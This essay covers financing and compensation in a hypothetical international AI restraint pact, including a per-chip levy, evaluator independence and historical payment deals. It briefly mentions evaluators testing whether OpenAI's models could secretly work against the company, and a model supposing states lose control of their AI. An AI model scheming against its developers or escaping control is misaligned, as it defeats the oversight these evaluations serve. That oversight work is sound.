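AI companies currently choose their own outside evaluators. In September, Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies and suggested METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators.

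METR takes no money from the AI companies it evaluates or from their employees, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*. Donors fund it instead, and in August it said it had raised $71 million in six months. But METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they measure and sell use of a model. METR could buy tokens for a public model, but it would need the developer's agreement to get access to an unreleased one.

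El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Few people outside AI companies have the necessary experience, so an evaluator with no such ties might not be very good at the work. Refusing payment from AI companies doesn't remove every financial incentive, since evaluators may hope to work for one later.

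On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the company's first assessors. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions, METR will study alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, which makes its role closer to a consultant's than an inspector's.

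The terms of Apollo's assessment give OpenAI considerable control over what Apollo can publish. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

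thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Many AI safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told a different story, as CNBC reported: they believed the company had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Whichever account is correct, employees who fear for their jobs will probably tell evaluators less, whoever pays the evaluators.

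The White House accord gives little detail about the external auditors that its signatories promised to engage. A legal commentary on Mondaq points out that it has no rules on their qualifications or independence and does not require companies to publish their reports. The present arrangements are:

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluations | The AI company that admits it | METR's donors, with access and tokens from AI companies |
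| Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear |
| External auditors under the White House accord | Each company | Not specified |

Illinois's SB 315 concerns annual audits of AI developers. A legal duty of this kind ensures that audits take place, but it was not enough in Gujarat. Developers can still look for a lenient auditor unless the law gives someone else the power to choose the auditor and set the fee.

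METR's refusal of company money is probably the best protection available under a voluntary system, but it depends on donors who could lose interest, and it would be hard to extend to every company in a large agreement. If each of Curl's 45 companies had a permanent team of six evaluators, the teams would cost $67.5 million a year at the $250,000 assumed earlier for an inspector. Repeating a fifth of their work would bring the total to $81 million. Even if AI specialists cost twice as much, the example pact could pay for them from its $500 million after spending $250 million on inspectors at data centres. The companies could provide that money through a levy, without hiring any evaluators themselves.

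### A levy of $25 a chip

Oil companies already pay a levy, based on the tonnes they receive by sea, to compensate victims of tanker spills. For AI the obvious measure is chips. The earlier calculations for the example pact assumed that its members had declared 10 million chips. If this number has doubled by the time the levy starts, the rate is:

$500 million ÷ 20 million chips = $25 per chip per year

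A levy of $25 per chip per year is 0.025% of the projected hardware cost of $100,000 per chip. A company with 2 million chips would owe $50 million a year, and one with 10,000 would owe $250,000. If the members instead divided the $500 million equally among 45 companies as a licence fee, each would owe $11.1 million. Compared with the levy, the larger company would pay $39 million less and the smaller one would pay 44 times as much.

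Chip owners would try to pass the levy on to their customers. Over a year of continuous use, a $25 levy comes to about 0.3 cents an hour, compared with the $2.28 an hour that the hardware loses in value. A customer who spent $1 million renting chips would pay at most about $1,250 more. If the pact limited the number of chips, owners might have to absorb the levy, because prices would depend on how much customers were willing to pay for a fixed supply, and the levy would not change that. This matters little at $25 a chip, but owners would object more if the members also used the levy to pay for equipment and compute access, which would raise it to $375 a chip in the first year and $125 in each year after.

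As with dues based on declared compute, companies would gain more by arguing about what counts as a chip than by hiding chips. For example, if one new chip does the work of ten old ones, a charge per chip lets its owner pay a tenth as much for the same capacity. The members could avoid this by charging for computing capacity, measured in H100 equivalents. Companies that hide chips to evade the limits on training would also avoid the levy, but they might still want to deduct the cost of those chips from their taxable profits. Inspectors would have good reason to visit a company that deducts the cost of 100,000 chips but pays the levy on only 90,000.

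Collecting the money from manufacturers when they sell the chips would be simpler, since there are so few manufacturers. If chips last five years, 4 million sales a year would maintain a stock of 20 million, and a single charge of $125 per chip would raise the same $500 million. But a successful restraint agreement might reduce sales. If sales fell by half, the charge would raise only $250 million in the first year, although members would still have 18 million chips to inspect. An annual levy of $25 on chips in use would raise $450 million that year. Its income would fall to $250 million only after five years, when the stock had shrunk to 10 million.

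The members can prevent even this slower decline by setting the budget first and adjusting the rate each year, as the NRC does. In 2026 the return of the Palisades plant in Michigan raised the number of reactors sharing the bill from 94 to 95. Without it, the owners of the other reactors would have paid about $59,000 more per reactor. If the number of chips fell to 10 million, the levy would double to $50 per chip. If it fell to 1 million, the levy would be $500, only 0.5% of the price of the hardware.

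Setting the budget first also avoids giving the verification body a financial reason to oppose tighter limits. With a fixed rate, the body would receive more money whenever companies installed more chips. The members could still increase the budget when there was more compute to inspect, but they would have to decide to do so.

A levy could still leave the body dependent on a few large companies. If one company owned a quarter of the 20 million chips, it would owe $125 million a year and could threaten to withhold it during an investigation. The pact could avoid this by requiring each government to pay the full amount for the chips on its territory, whether or not it had collected the levy. A company in A that refused to pay would be in dispute with A's tax authority, and the inspectors would still receive their money.

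## Compensating states that give up a capability

The largest cost in the example pact, ahead of inspectors and equipment, is the $2 billion of compute access a year promised to the thirty smaller members for joining. Some agreements need no such payments because every party gains enough from restraint to accept it, but when some parties expect to lose by joining, somebody has to cover their losses.

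### When states would restrain themselves

Two papers from 2026 use game theory to ask when rivals in AI would hold back without being paid. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI and both states suffer a disaster. A state that pauses can still win, though more slowly, and runs no such risk. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause as well when:

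C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15 ÷ σ)) × P − 1

C is the cost of a disaster, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits to 1 if the winner takes everything. σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and P is the rival's chance of winning if both pause.

Suppose the winner takes everything, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 73% of the time if both paused. The leader is then willing to pause if a disaster would be at least 0.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The follower has less to lose by gambling, so its threshold is 2.8. If both governments think a disaster would be 3 times as bad as a safe win is good, a joint pause is stable and neither has to pay the other.

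If they put it at 2, only the leader is willing to join a pause. The follower expects 0.27 from a joint pause and 0.34 from racing while the leader pauses. The leader can predict this, so both race. Roussel and colleagues do not include payments, but their formulas imply that a payment of just over 0.07, conditional on the follower pausing, would remove its incentive to cheat. The leader could afford this, because it expects 0.73 from a joint pause and only 0.32 from a race. If a safe win were worth $1 trillion, the payment would be about $73 billion. Even with the payment, the follower would race if it expected the leader to race.

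These thresholds depend on doubtful assumptions. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys in which 38–51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. If the risk were 5%, the follower's threshold would rise from 2.8 to 4.8. In the model, each state also chooses only once, and both have the same estimate of the damage. For compensation, the most important assumption is probably that a paused state keeps its chance of winning. A halt like MIRI's could delay any win for decades, which would make a joint pause worth less than the model implies, especially to the leader.

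Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate that neither controls. When the more advanced company gets ahead of it, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits permanently. Both do better by keeping level with safety research than by racing when:

yearly risk of disaster from racing ≥ (1 − g) × yearly profit growth from racing

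Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum speed of AI development. If profits would grow by 20% a year in a race and g is one half, slowing AI development to the speed of safety research gives 10% growth without the risk of racing. The companies should therefore prefer restraint if that risk is at least 10% a year.

When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is intermediate, racing and restraint can both be stable, depending on what each company expects the other to do, so better information may help more than money. When it is high, only restraint is stable. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new models until they release them, because a company that cheats can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

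In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint also reduces the leader's profits, because the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits while the follower keeps racing to catch up. They think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but a government would also care about the military and diplomatic value of being ahead.

Few of the thirty smaller members of the example pact could expect to lead in AI, so they would lose little strategically from a pause. But if A and B prevent a catastrophe, the thirty are safer whether or not they join. Each can therefore hold out for a better offer, and A and B may have to make one if they need its data centres under inspection. Such a transfer can secure consent as long as the total gain exceeds the total cost, as the earlier example of A and B showed.

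States have compensated one another for restraint in several ways:

| Agreement | Given up | Payment | Main payers | Did payment continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur Seal Convention, 1911 | Hunting seals at sea | Shares of the skins taken on land | United States and Russia | Until 1941 |
| Montreal Protocol's fund, 1990 | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Extra cost of substitutes | Richer countries | Yes, though donors have cut it |
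| Ukraine, 1994 | Nuclear warheads | Reactor fuel, debt relief and security assurances | Russia and the United States | The fuel arrived, but Russia broke its assurances |
| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium production | Two reactors and fuel oil | South Korea, Japan and the United States | Oil stopped in 2002 and construction in 2003 |

### A share of the catch

In the early twentieth century, hunters at sea were wiping out the fur seals of the North Pacific. They killed many nursing females, whose pups then starved on shore, and they failed to recover many of the seals they shot. Killing a limited number of young males on the breeding islands would have produced more skins in the long run. But the islands belonged to the United States, Russia and Japan, while many of the hunters at sea were Canadian or Japanese.

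The *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* of 1911 banned hunting at sea and divided the catch from the islands. The United States and Russia each gave 15% of their skins to Canada, which Britain represented, and 15% to Japan. Japan had a smaller herd and gave 10% of its skins to each of the other three. Because the compensation was a fixed share of the catch, nobody had to estimate what the hunters would have earned at sea. If the United States took 20,000 skins in a year, Canada and Japan received 3,000 each and the United States kept 14,000.

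A share of the catch provides no compensation in a year without a catch, so the United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each at the start. This was an advance, which it recovered by keeping some of their skins, valued at London prices less transport. The countries could appoint an umpire if they disagreed about the value. Canada and Japan were each entitled to at least 1,000 skins a year from the American herd. If the United States stopped commercial killing altogether, it owed each $10,000 a year instead, which it could recover later with 4% interest. If the herd fell below 100,000 seals, it could stop the killing without owing anything.

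These terms soon mattered, because in 1912 Congress suspended commercial killing for five years. The American herd grew from a couple of hundred thousand seals to well over a million by the 1940s. The convention ended in 1941 after Japan withdrew, complaining that the seals were eating too many fish. In 1957 the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals* restored the ban on hunting at sea and set up a joint commission, and the parties resumed sharing skins.

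The payments lasted 30 years partly because restraint produced the skins that funded them. Canada and Japan also received more as the herd recovered, so they had a reason to want the ban to work. But if the thirty states received a share of A's and B's compute, they would get more whenever A and B installed more chips, so they might oppose a limit on chips.

### Paying the extra cost

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, many of them used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Developing countries had caused little of the damage, and China and India initially stayed out. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the "agreed incremental costs" of complying. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined, which both later did.

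An incremental cost is the extra cost of complying, compared with what the country or factory would otherwise have spent. Suppose a refrigerator factory has to stop using a banned coolant. The calculation might look like this:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| New production line | $3.0 million |
| Old equipment the factory would have replaced anyway | −$0.8 million |
| More expensive coolant, $400,000 a year for two years | +$0.8 million |
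| Savings on materials, $150,000 a year for two years | −$0.3 million |
| Incremental cost | $2.7 million |
| Deduction because a company from a rich country owns 20% | −$0.54 million |
| Grant | $2.16 million |

Several of these lines can be disputed. The factory has a reason to claim that its old equipment would have lasted for years, because this could raise the grant by up to $0.64 million. A committee with equal numbers of donors and recipients decides what the Fund will accept. The Fund covers higher running costs only for a limited period. It does not pay to convert production lines built after a cut-off date, or for the profits a country might have made by selling the banned chemicals.

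Only the richer parties to the Montreal Protocol pay into its Multilateral Fund, in shares adapted from the UN budget scale. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*, new contributions for 2024–2026 came to $175.2 million a year. The United States pays its usual 22%, or $38.5 million. The other donors' UN shares add up to about 46%, so the Fund multiplies each by 1.69 to cover the remaining 78%. Japan's share rises from 8.0% to 13.6% and Germany's from 6.1% to 10.4%. China pays nothing because the protocol counts it as a developing country, although it pays 20% of the UN's regular budget.

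Donors have paid into the Fund for more than three decades, and parties have phased out over 99% of ozone-depleting substances. Since 2016 the protocol has also covered hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. The Fund has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of plans to cut HFCs in 91 countries, or about $1.9 million per country, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

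The donors have become less generous, however. They promised $475 million in new money for 2021–2023, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022), and $525.6 million for 2024–2026. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, but only $360 million of it was new, and the rest was left over from earlier years. The protocol's technical experts had estimated the need at $1.23–1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the agreed budget covers 41–57% of that. The leftover money suggests that slow spending is part of the problem, but a country that permanently gives something up should not assume that its compensation will last.

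An AI agreement could use the same formula. Suppose one of the thirty countries planned to spend $300 million a year training and running its own model for hospitals and government offices. The pact bars it from training one, so it instead pays $360 million a year for a foreign service and $40 million to protect its data. Its incremental cost is $100 million a year. If the foreign service cost only $200 million, the country would save $60 million a year, and the formula would award it nothing for losing its independence from foreign suppliers. Incremental cost works well for compensating a country that has to replace a service, but it does not measure the strategic value of being able to produce that service at home.

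### Credits that rewarded waste

The Montreal Protocol also covers HFC-23, a by-product that factories release when they make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Over a century, a tonne of it traps more than 14,000 times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Factories can destroy it cheaply by burning it. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries earned a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the atmosphere. They could sell the credits to governments and companies in richer countries.

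The credits made the waste worth more than the product. A factory that made 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year might also have produced 300 tonnes of HFC-23, a by-product rate of 3%. The scheme counted each tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning it all earned 3.5 million credits. At €10 each, a typical price in the late 2000s, these were worth €35 million, while burning the gas cost well under €1 million. The refrigerant might sell for €10–20 million. If the factory had improved its process to cut the by-product rate to 1%, it would have lost about €23 million a year in credits.

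The scheme's designers had expected some of this, so they admitted only existing factories and limited both the output and the by-product rate that could earn credits. But monitoring data showed that some factories produced more HFC-23 when they could earn credits for it than when they could not. In 2015 Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported a similar pattern in Russia, where factories under a related scheme with weaker limits increased their waste gases to unprecedented levels once they could earn more credits by producing more. The UN board that ran the Clean Development Mechanism cut the creditable by-product rate to 1% in 2011, and the European Union banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market in 2013.

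Emissions did not then fall as reported. NRDC, an American environmental group, describes a gap after 2014 between the HFC-23 emissions that countries reported and those scientists inferred from the atmosphere. It peaked in 2019 at 15,000 tonnes, equivalent to 222 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The gap shows that reports of destruction were unreliable, but its timing does not prove that factories released the gas because they had lost their credits. The gap still existed in November 2026, when the parties to the Montreal Protocol asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily.

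The Multilateral Fund now also supports the destruction of HFC-23, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*. A grant based on the cost of destruction is much safer than one based on the value of the avoided damage, because it gives producers little profit from making more of the gas.

An AI agreement would create the same problem if it paid governments for each large training project they cancelled. A country with no serious plans could announce a $5 billion training centre and claim compensation for not building it. The members could prevent this by basing compensation on what each country had spent before negotiations began. A country that really was about to start building would then receive little, but paying for unverified plans would encourage every member to announce them.

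### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory, although Russia controlled the launch codes. In January 1994 the presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed that Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia. Russia would dismantle them, and Ukraine would receive fuel for its nuclear power stations in return for the highly enriched uranium inside. This uranium had a commercial price because it could be diluted and sold as reactor fuel, so the three governments could agree on an exchange without putting a price on the ability to threaten Moscow.

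They also divided the exchange into steps. Within ten months, Ukraine would ship at least 200 warheads and Russia would supply fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million for this and recovered the money from a larger contract to buy uranium from Russian weapons. In private letters, Russia agreed to cancel some of Ukraine's oil and gas debt in return for the shorter-range warheads that Ukraine had given up by 1992.

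Ukraine received the fuel, and the last warheads left the country in June 1996. It also received security assurances in Budapest in December 1994, when the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. None of them promised to defend it. Russia broke these assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

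Historians disagree about whether the warheads would have protected Ukraine, which would have needed time and money to gain control of and maintain them. But Ukraine gave them up permanently in return for a promise that had to be kept indefinitely. After 1996 it had no warheads left to withhold if another party broke that promise.

### North Korea's reactors

In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme and eventually dismantle it. The programme had one small working reactor, two larger ones under construction and a plant for separating plutonium. In return, the United States would arrange for North Korea to receive two modern power reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each, with a target date of 2003. It would also arrange for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first of these reactors was ready.

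The governments presented the oil as a replacement for lost energy. Burning 500,000 tonnes in a power station would generate a little over 200 megawatts all year round, slightly less than the three frozen reactors were designed to supply. But only the smallest of them had been running, and it produced hardly any electricity, so the oil replaced electricity that North Korea had planned to produce. The new reactors would have supplied about eight times as much as the frozen ones were designed to.

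The United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to deliver the reactors and oil, and the European Union joined later. KEDO estimated that the reactors would cost $4.6 billion. South Korea promised 70%, or $3.2 billion, and Japan promised about $1 billion, which left nearly $400 million that no one had firmly agreed to pay. The United States paid for most of the oil, spending around $400 million over the life of the project. North Korea was supposed to repay the cost of the reactors without interest over 20 years.

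The United States had negotiated the deal, but South Korea was to pay most of the cost. Some members of Congress opposed it from the start and limited the money for oil, so deliveries were often late. Construction was years behind schedule, and workers didn't pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002.

That October, American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. KEDO stopped delivering oil after November. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and resumed plutonium production. KEDO suspended construction later that year and cancelled the reactors in 2006, after spending about $1.5 billion on them. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon the same year.

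The deal froze plutonium production at North Korea's known sites for eight years, which was probably worth more than it cost. But almost all the promised value was in two reactors that North Korea could not use for at least a decade. In the meantime it received only oil, and it could restart its old reactor within months if it left the deal. A payment schedule that followed the pace of the freeze more closely would have given both sides more to lose if the deal collapsed.

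### What A and B could offer

The best-known in-kind bargain for giving up a military technology is in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and under Article IV, parties that can should help others use nuclear energy peacefully. The IAEA provides some of this help, for example with cancer treatment and water management. Many countries benefit from it, and the IAEA can inspect the facilities it assists.

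Peaceful help can also bring a country closer to a weapon. India, which never joined the treaty, used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor for its 1974 test. Iran has cited Article IV to defend its uranium enrichment. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 after the Soviet Union promised it power reactors, which it never received.

Compute raises the same difficulty, but A and B can supply it without handing over the chips. If the thirty use chips remotely in A's and B's data centres, inspectors can monitor the work, and A and B can cut off a member that breaks the limits more easily than anyone could switch off a reactor from abroad. However, the thirty have to trust A and B with their data and depend on them for a service that either could withdraw in an unrelated dispute.

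Access to permitted models would be cheaper still, because a company that has already trained a model can serve another user for little more than the cost of running it. But A should not send the thirty a model's weights merely to save money, because it could never take them back. A member could copy the weights, remove the model's safeguards or use it as the starting point for further training.

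Cash is the easiest form of compensation to value, but payers have the least control over how it is spent. An equal share of the $2 billion would give each of the thirty about $67 million a year. At the 2025 prices given earlier, that would buy about 2,100 H100s, not counting the building and electricity. Running at half speed, these chips could reach MIRI's training ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 11 days. Inspectors might find the chips, but A and B's money would already have funded the violation.

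A and B could also offer the security benefits that Scher and colleagues suggest. A smaller country might stop its AI programme if A promised to protect it from attacks by AI-enabled rivals. A would spend almost nothing on this promise until an attack occurred, so the smaller country might doubt it. A could make the promise more credible by delivering something immediately, such as defensive software and staff to help install it. Scher and colleagues would use economic sanctions where stronger incentives were needed, so a reluctant country would compare the offer with a penalty as well as with the status quo.

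Compute access is probably the best main form of compensation for the example pact, because inspectors can monitor it and A and B can adjust the amount each year. A country with very few users for compute might prefer help with electricity supply or medical equipment. Any such substitute should be easy for the other members to value and hard for the country to use for prohibited AI.

### Dividing the $2 billion

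If a chip costs the projected $100,000 and lasts five years, its hardware costs $20,000 a year, before electricity and staff. The $2 billion would therefore cover about 100,000 chips, or 1% of the 10 million that the members have declared. That averages about 3,300 chips for each of the thirty members.

If A and B divide this cost by the compute they hold, A pays 60 parts for every 20 that B pays, or 75% to 25%. Two other rules would shift part of the cost to B:

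| Rule | A pays per year | B pays per year |
|---|---|---|
| By compute held | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Equally | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| In the ratio of their UN-style shares, 22 to 20 | $1.05 billion | $0.95 billion |

Dividing by compute seems the fairest, because each country would lend the same fraction of its chips. A would lend 75,000 of its 6 million and B would lend 25,000 of its 2 million, or 1.25% in each case. Under an equal split, B would lend 2.5% of its chips and A only 0.83%. B could also argue for lending less because A would keep its lead if both countries paused where they are, so A may gain more from keeping the thirty in the pact.

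The thirty would depend heavily on A under this rule. If A stopped supplying compute, they would lose three-quarters of their benefit, and B would have to lend 5% of its chips to make up the loss. If the verification body were paid from a different source, its inspectors could at least keep working while the members argued.

A and B would also have to agree on what their contributions are worth. Suppose chips rent for $2.50 an hour on the open market, but A credits itself with $4 an hour for lending its own. Its $1.5 billion contribution would provide only about $940 million of compute at market prices. The members could copy the fur seal arrangement, which used a public market price and an umpire. If hardware prices fall quickly, they should also review the $2 billion every year or two, since it would buy more compute than the thirty had accepted as fair.

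The thirty would then have to divide the compute among themselves. Equal shares of $67 million would be simple but would not reflect what each country gives up. Suppose five of the thirty have serious AI programmes and the other 25 have almost none. The group could reserve $1 billion for the five, or $200 million each, and give the others $40 million each.

The five would probably need larger payments to stay in the agreement, but those payments would also reward countries for looking dangerous. The members could limit this by basing payments on what each country spent before negotiations began, as with the rule against paying for cancelled plans. They could also give every member a basic share, so that a country that had never tried to build frontier AI still received something.

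### Why a lost lead has no agreed price

The American lead in AI is much harder to value than compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would give up that lead, but they argue that the United States should accept this because continuing to race is more dangerous. They may be right, but an American president who disagreed about the danger would want to know what the country would receive in exchange.

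The model by Roussel and colleagues shows how much an estimate of that value could vary. If both states pause, the benefit of being ahead, compared with being level, is:

value of the lead = W × (leader's chance of winning − 0.5)

With the earlier figures, the leader has a 73% chance of winning and the winner takes everything, so the lead is worth 0.23 of a safe win. If uncertainty about what superintelligence requires is twice as high, the same technical lead gives only a 62% chance. If the winner's advantage is also 0.7 instead of 1, the lead's value falls to 0.09 of a safe win. If a safe win is worth $10 trillion, the lead is worth $2.3 trillion in the first case and about $0.9 trillion in the last. Nobody can measure the uncertainty or the winner's advantage well enough to say which estimate is closer to the truth.

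Each side also has a reason to choose figures that favor it. A would stress the size of its lead when asking for compensation, while B would point out that a six-month lead might disappear anyway. Seal skins and uranium had market prices that could settle such an argument, but A's lead has none. A would probably refuse any price B could pay, because much of the lead's value comes from B not having it.

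The parties may do better not to buy A's lead at all. If both sides freeze their capabilities, A keeps its current advantage during the pause and needs less compensation than if B were allowed to catch up. A and B could also exchange concessions that neither can put a monetary value on, such as a slower pace in A for more intrusive inspections in B. Each government would then only have to decide whether it preferred the whole exchange to a race. They would still need to agree on what happens after the pause, when A's six-month lead may matter little.

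### Delivering in stages

When a country gives up a capability all at once, it has to trust the payer to keep paying. If the payer delivers everything first, it has to trust the country to comply. Dividing the exchange into steps limits what either can lose. Suppose one of the five more advanced members has a state-owned training centre and is due $200 million of compute a year. A and B could open access in four steps:

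1. The country declares its chips and receives the first $50 million of annual access.
2. Inspectors check the declaration and install monitoring equipment. Access rises to $100 million a year.
3. The country removes some of the fast links between its chips, which leaves them useful for running models but much slower for training large ones. Access rises to $150 million.
4. After a year of satisfactory inspections, access rises to the full $200 million and continues as long as the country complies.

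If the country stopped after the second step, A and B could end access worth $100 million a year, and they would already have an accurate declaration and some monitoring. If A and B stopped, the country would still have its links and could resume training. This is why the links come third. Ukraine's exchange of warheads for fuel worked in a similar way, although Ukraine could not take back the warheads it had shipped.

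An independent body should decide whether each step is complete. If either side could decide alone, A could save money by finding fault with the country's declaration, or the country could avoid inspection by claiming that A's compute was too slow. Both sides also need to know what happens when a delivery is late for innocent reasons. KEDO's delays gave North Korea a complaint about American good faith long before the deal collapsed. A late delivery of compute could automatically postpone the country's next step by the same number of months, or oblige A to pay the market price of renting the missing capacity elsewhere.

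Staging protects the country less once it has taken the last irreversible step. A and B could make up for this by placing some of the chips in monitored data centres on the country's territory. If half of the 100,000 chips were spread equally among the thirty countries, each would hold about 1,700. A could no longer cut off the whole supply at once, but inspectors would have to make sure that the host did not use its chips for prohibited training.

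Even continuing payments lose their effect near a fixed end date. If the pact ran for ten years, an average member of the thirty would start with about $670 million of access still to come, but would have only $67 million left when the final year began. It might then decide that cheating was worth the risk. The Fur Seal Convention reduced this problem by continuing after its first 15 years unless a party gave a year's notice. Any party could also call a conference about an extension before those 15 years were up. A pact with a ten-year term could settle the next period's payments by the eighth year, while every member still had at least two years of benefits to lose.

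## Compensating companies that own chips and models

A government that joins a restraint agreement has to apply it to the companies on its territory, which own most of the chips and the leading models. Many of them would ask for compensation. The example pact sets nothing aside for this, because its $2 billion a year goes to the thirty smaller states, so A and B would have to pay their own companies or refuse. A company could claim for four kinds of loss:

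- The government seizes or destroys its chips.
- It keeps its chips but can no longer use them for some purposes, such as training large models.
- It has to cancel an investment, such as a half-built data centre, and loses what it has already spent.
- It loses profits that it expected from future models.

The MIRI draft would mostly restrict hardware rather than take it. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private ownership, as long as inspectors monitored them and the chips did only permitted work, such as running older models. Owners who had to move smaller clusters could still use their chips remotely. A company that keeps its chips can't claim their full price, so this design avoids the most expensive claims. Other claims would remain, because a data centre built for training may earn less from permitted work, and an owner whose chips must stay switched off loses almost as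 much as one whose chips are taken. Scher and colleagues present their text as an illustration and expect a real agreement to leave many details to separate arrangements. If compensation is one of those details, each government will have to settle it under its own law.

### When American law requires payment

The Takings Clause of the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Physical seizure is the clearest case. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court held that New York had taken property by making a building's owner accept a small cable television box on her roof. In 2015 the Court applied the same principle to movable goods, after the government required farmers to hand over part of their raisin crop. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate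 AI Firms* (2026) relies on *Loretto* to oppose Senator Sanders's proposal that the government take half the stock of major AI companies. A government that seized a company's chips would almost certainly have to pay for them.

*Loretto* might even apply to monitoring equipment, since a network tap that an inspector installs permanently in a private data centre is a lot like a cable box. The compensation would probably be small, because New York's standard payment for a cable box was one dollar. A government could also make the taps a condition of a licence to run a large data centre, which would be easier to defend.

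Rules that leave property with its owner are harder to challenge. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that a court begins by asking whether a rule has removed all economically beneficial use of the property. If so, the government has to pay. If some value remains, the court weighs three factors from *Penn Central* (1978), a case about New York City's refusal to allow a tower above Grand Central Terminal:

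- how much of the property's value the owner has lost
- whether the rule upset reasonable expectations on which the owner had invested
- whether the government's action resembles a seizure or a general rule for the public good

A ban on large training runs would leave most data centres with other work, so a court would probably apply the *Penn Central* test. Owners usually lose under this test, as the owners of Grand Central Terminal did in the original case. Companies could argue that they had spent billions of dollars while training was legal. The government could reply that some of the companies' executives had been asking for regulation for years.

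The law is less clear for models. Developers protect a model's weights mainly as trade secrets, which the Supreme Court recognised as property in 1984. A government would destroy that property by publishing the weights, whereas ordering the developer to lock them away would preserve the secret but prevent the developer from using it. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients, but the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. One thought disclosure wiped out the property, while the other thought the rule on compensation for complete loss covered only land. A developer that had to stop using a finished model could therefore have a strong or weak claim, depending on which judge was right.

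Musser also describes exceptions for emergencies and, to some extent, public health. In 1887 the Supreme Court let Kansas ban brewing without paying the brewers, and in 1952 it denied full compensation to oil companies whose Manila depots the US Army had destroyed to keep them from Japan. Japanese troops were already approaching Manila at the time, and nobody knows whether a court would also deny full compensation if the government acted on a disputed forecast of an AI catastrophe.

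No American court appears to have decided whether a limit on AI training requires compensation, and the closest cases don't settle the question. In March 2026 a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend a California law that makes developers describe their training data, finding that the company had not shown a threat to its trade secrets. xAI appealed. One scholar, Marien (2025), argues in *TakeTok* that the government would owe nothing for banning a foreign web service such as TikTok.

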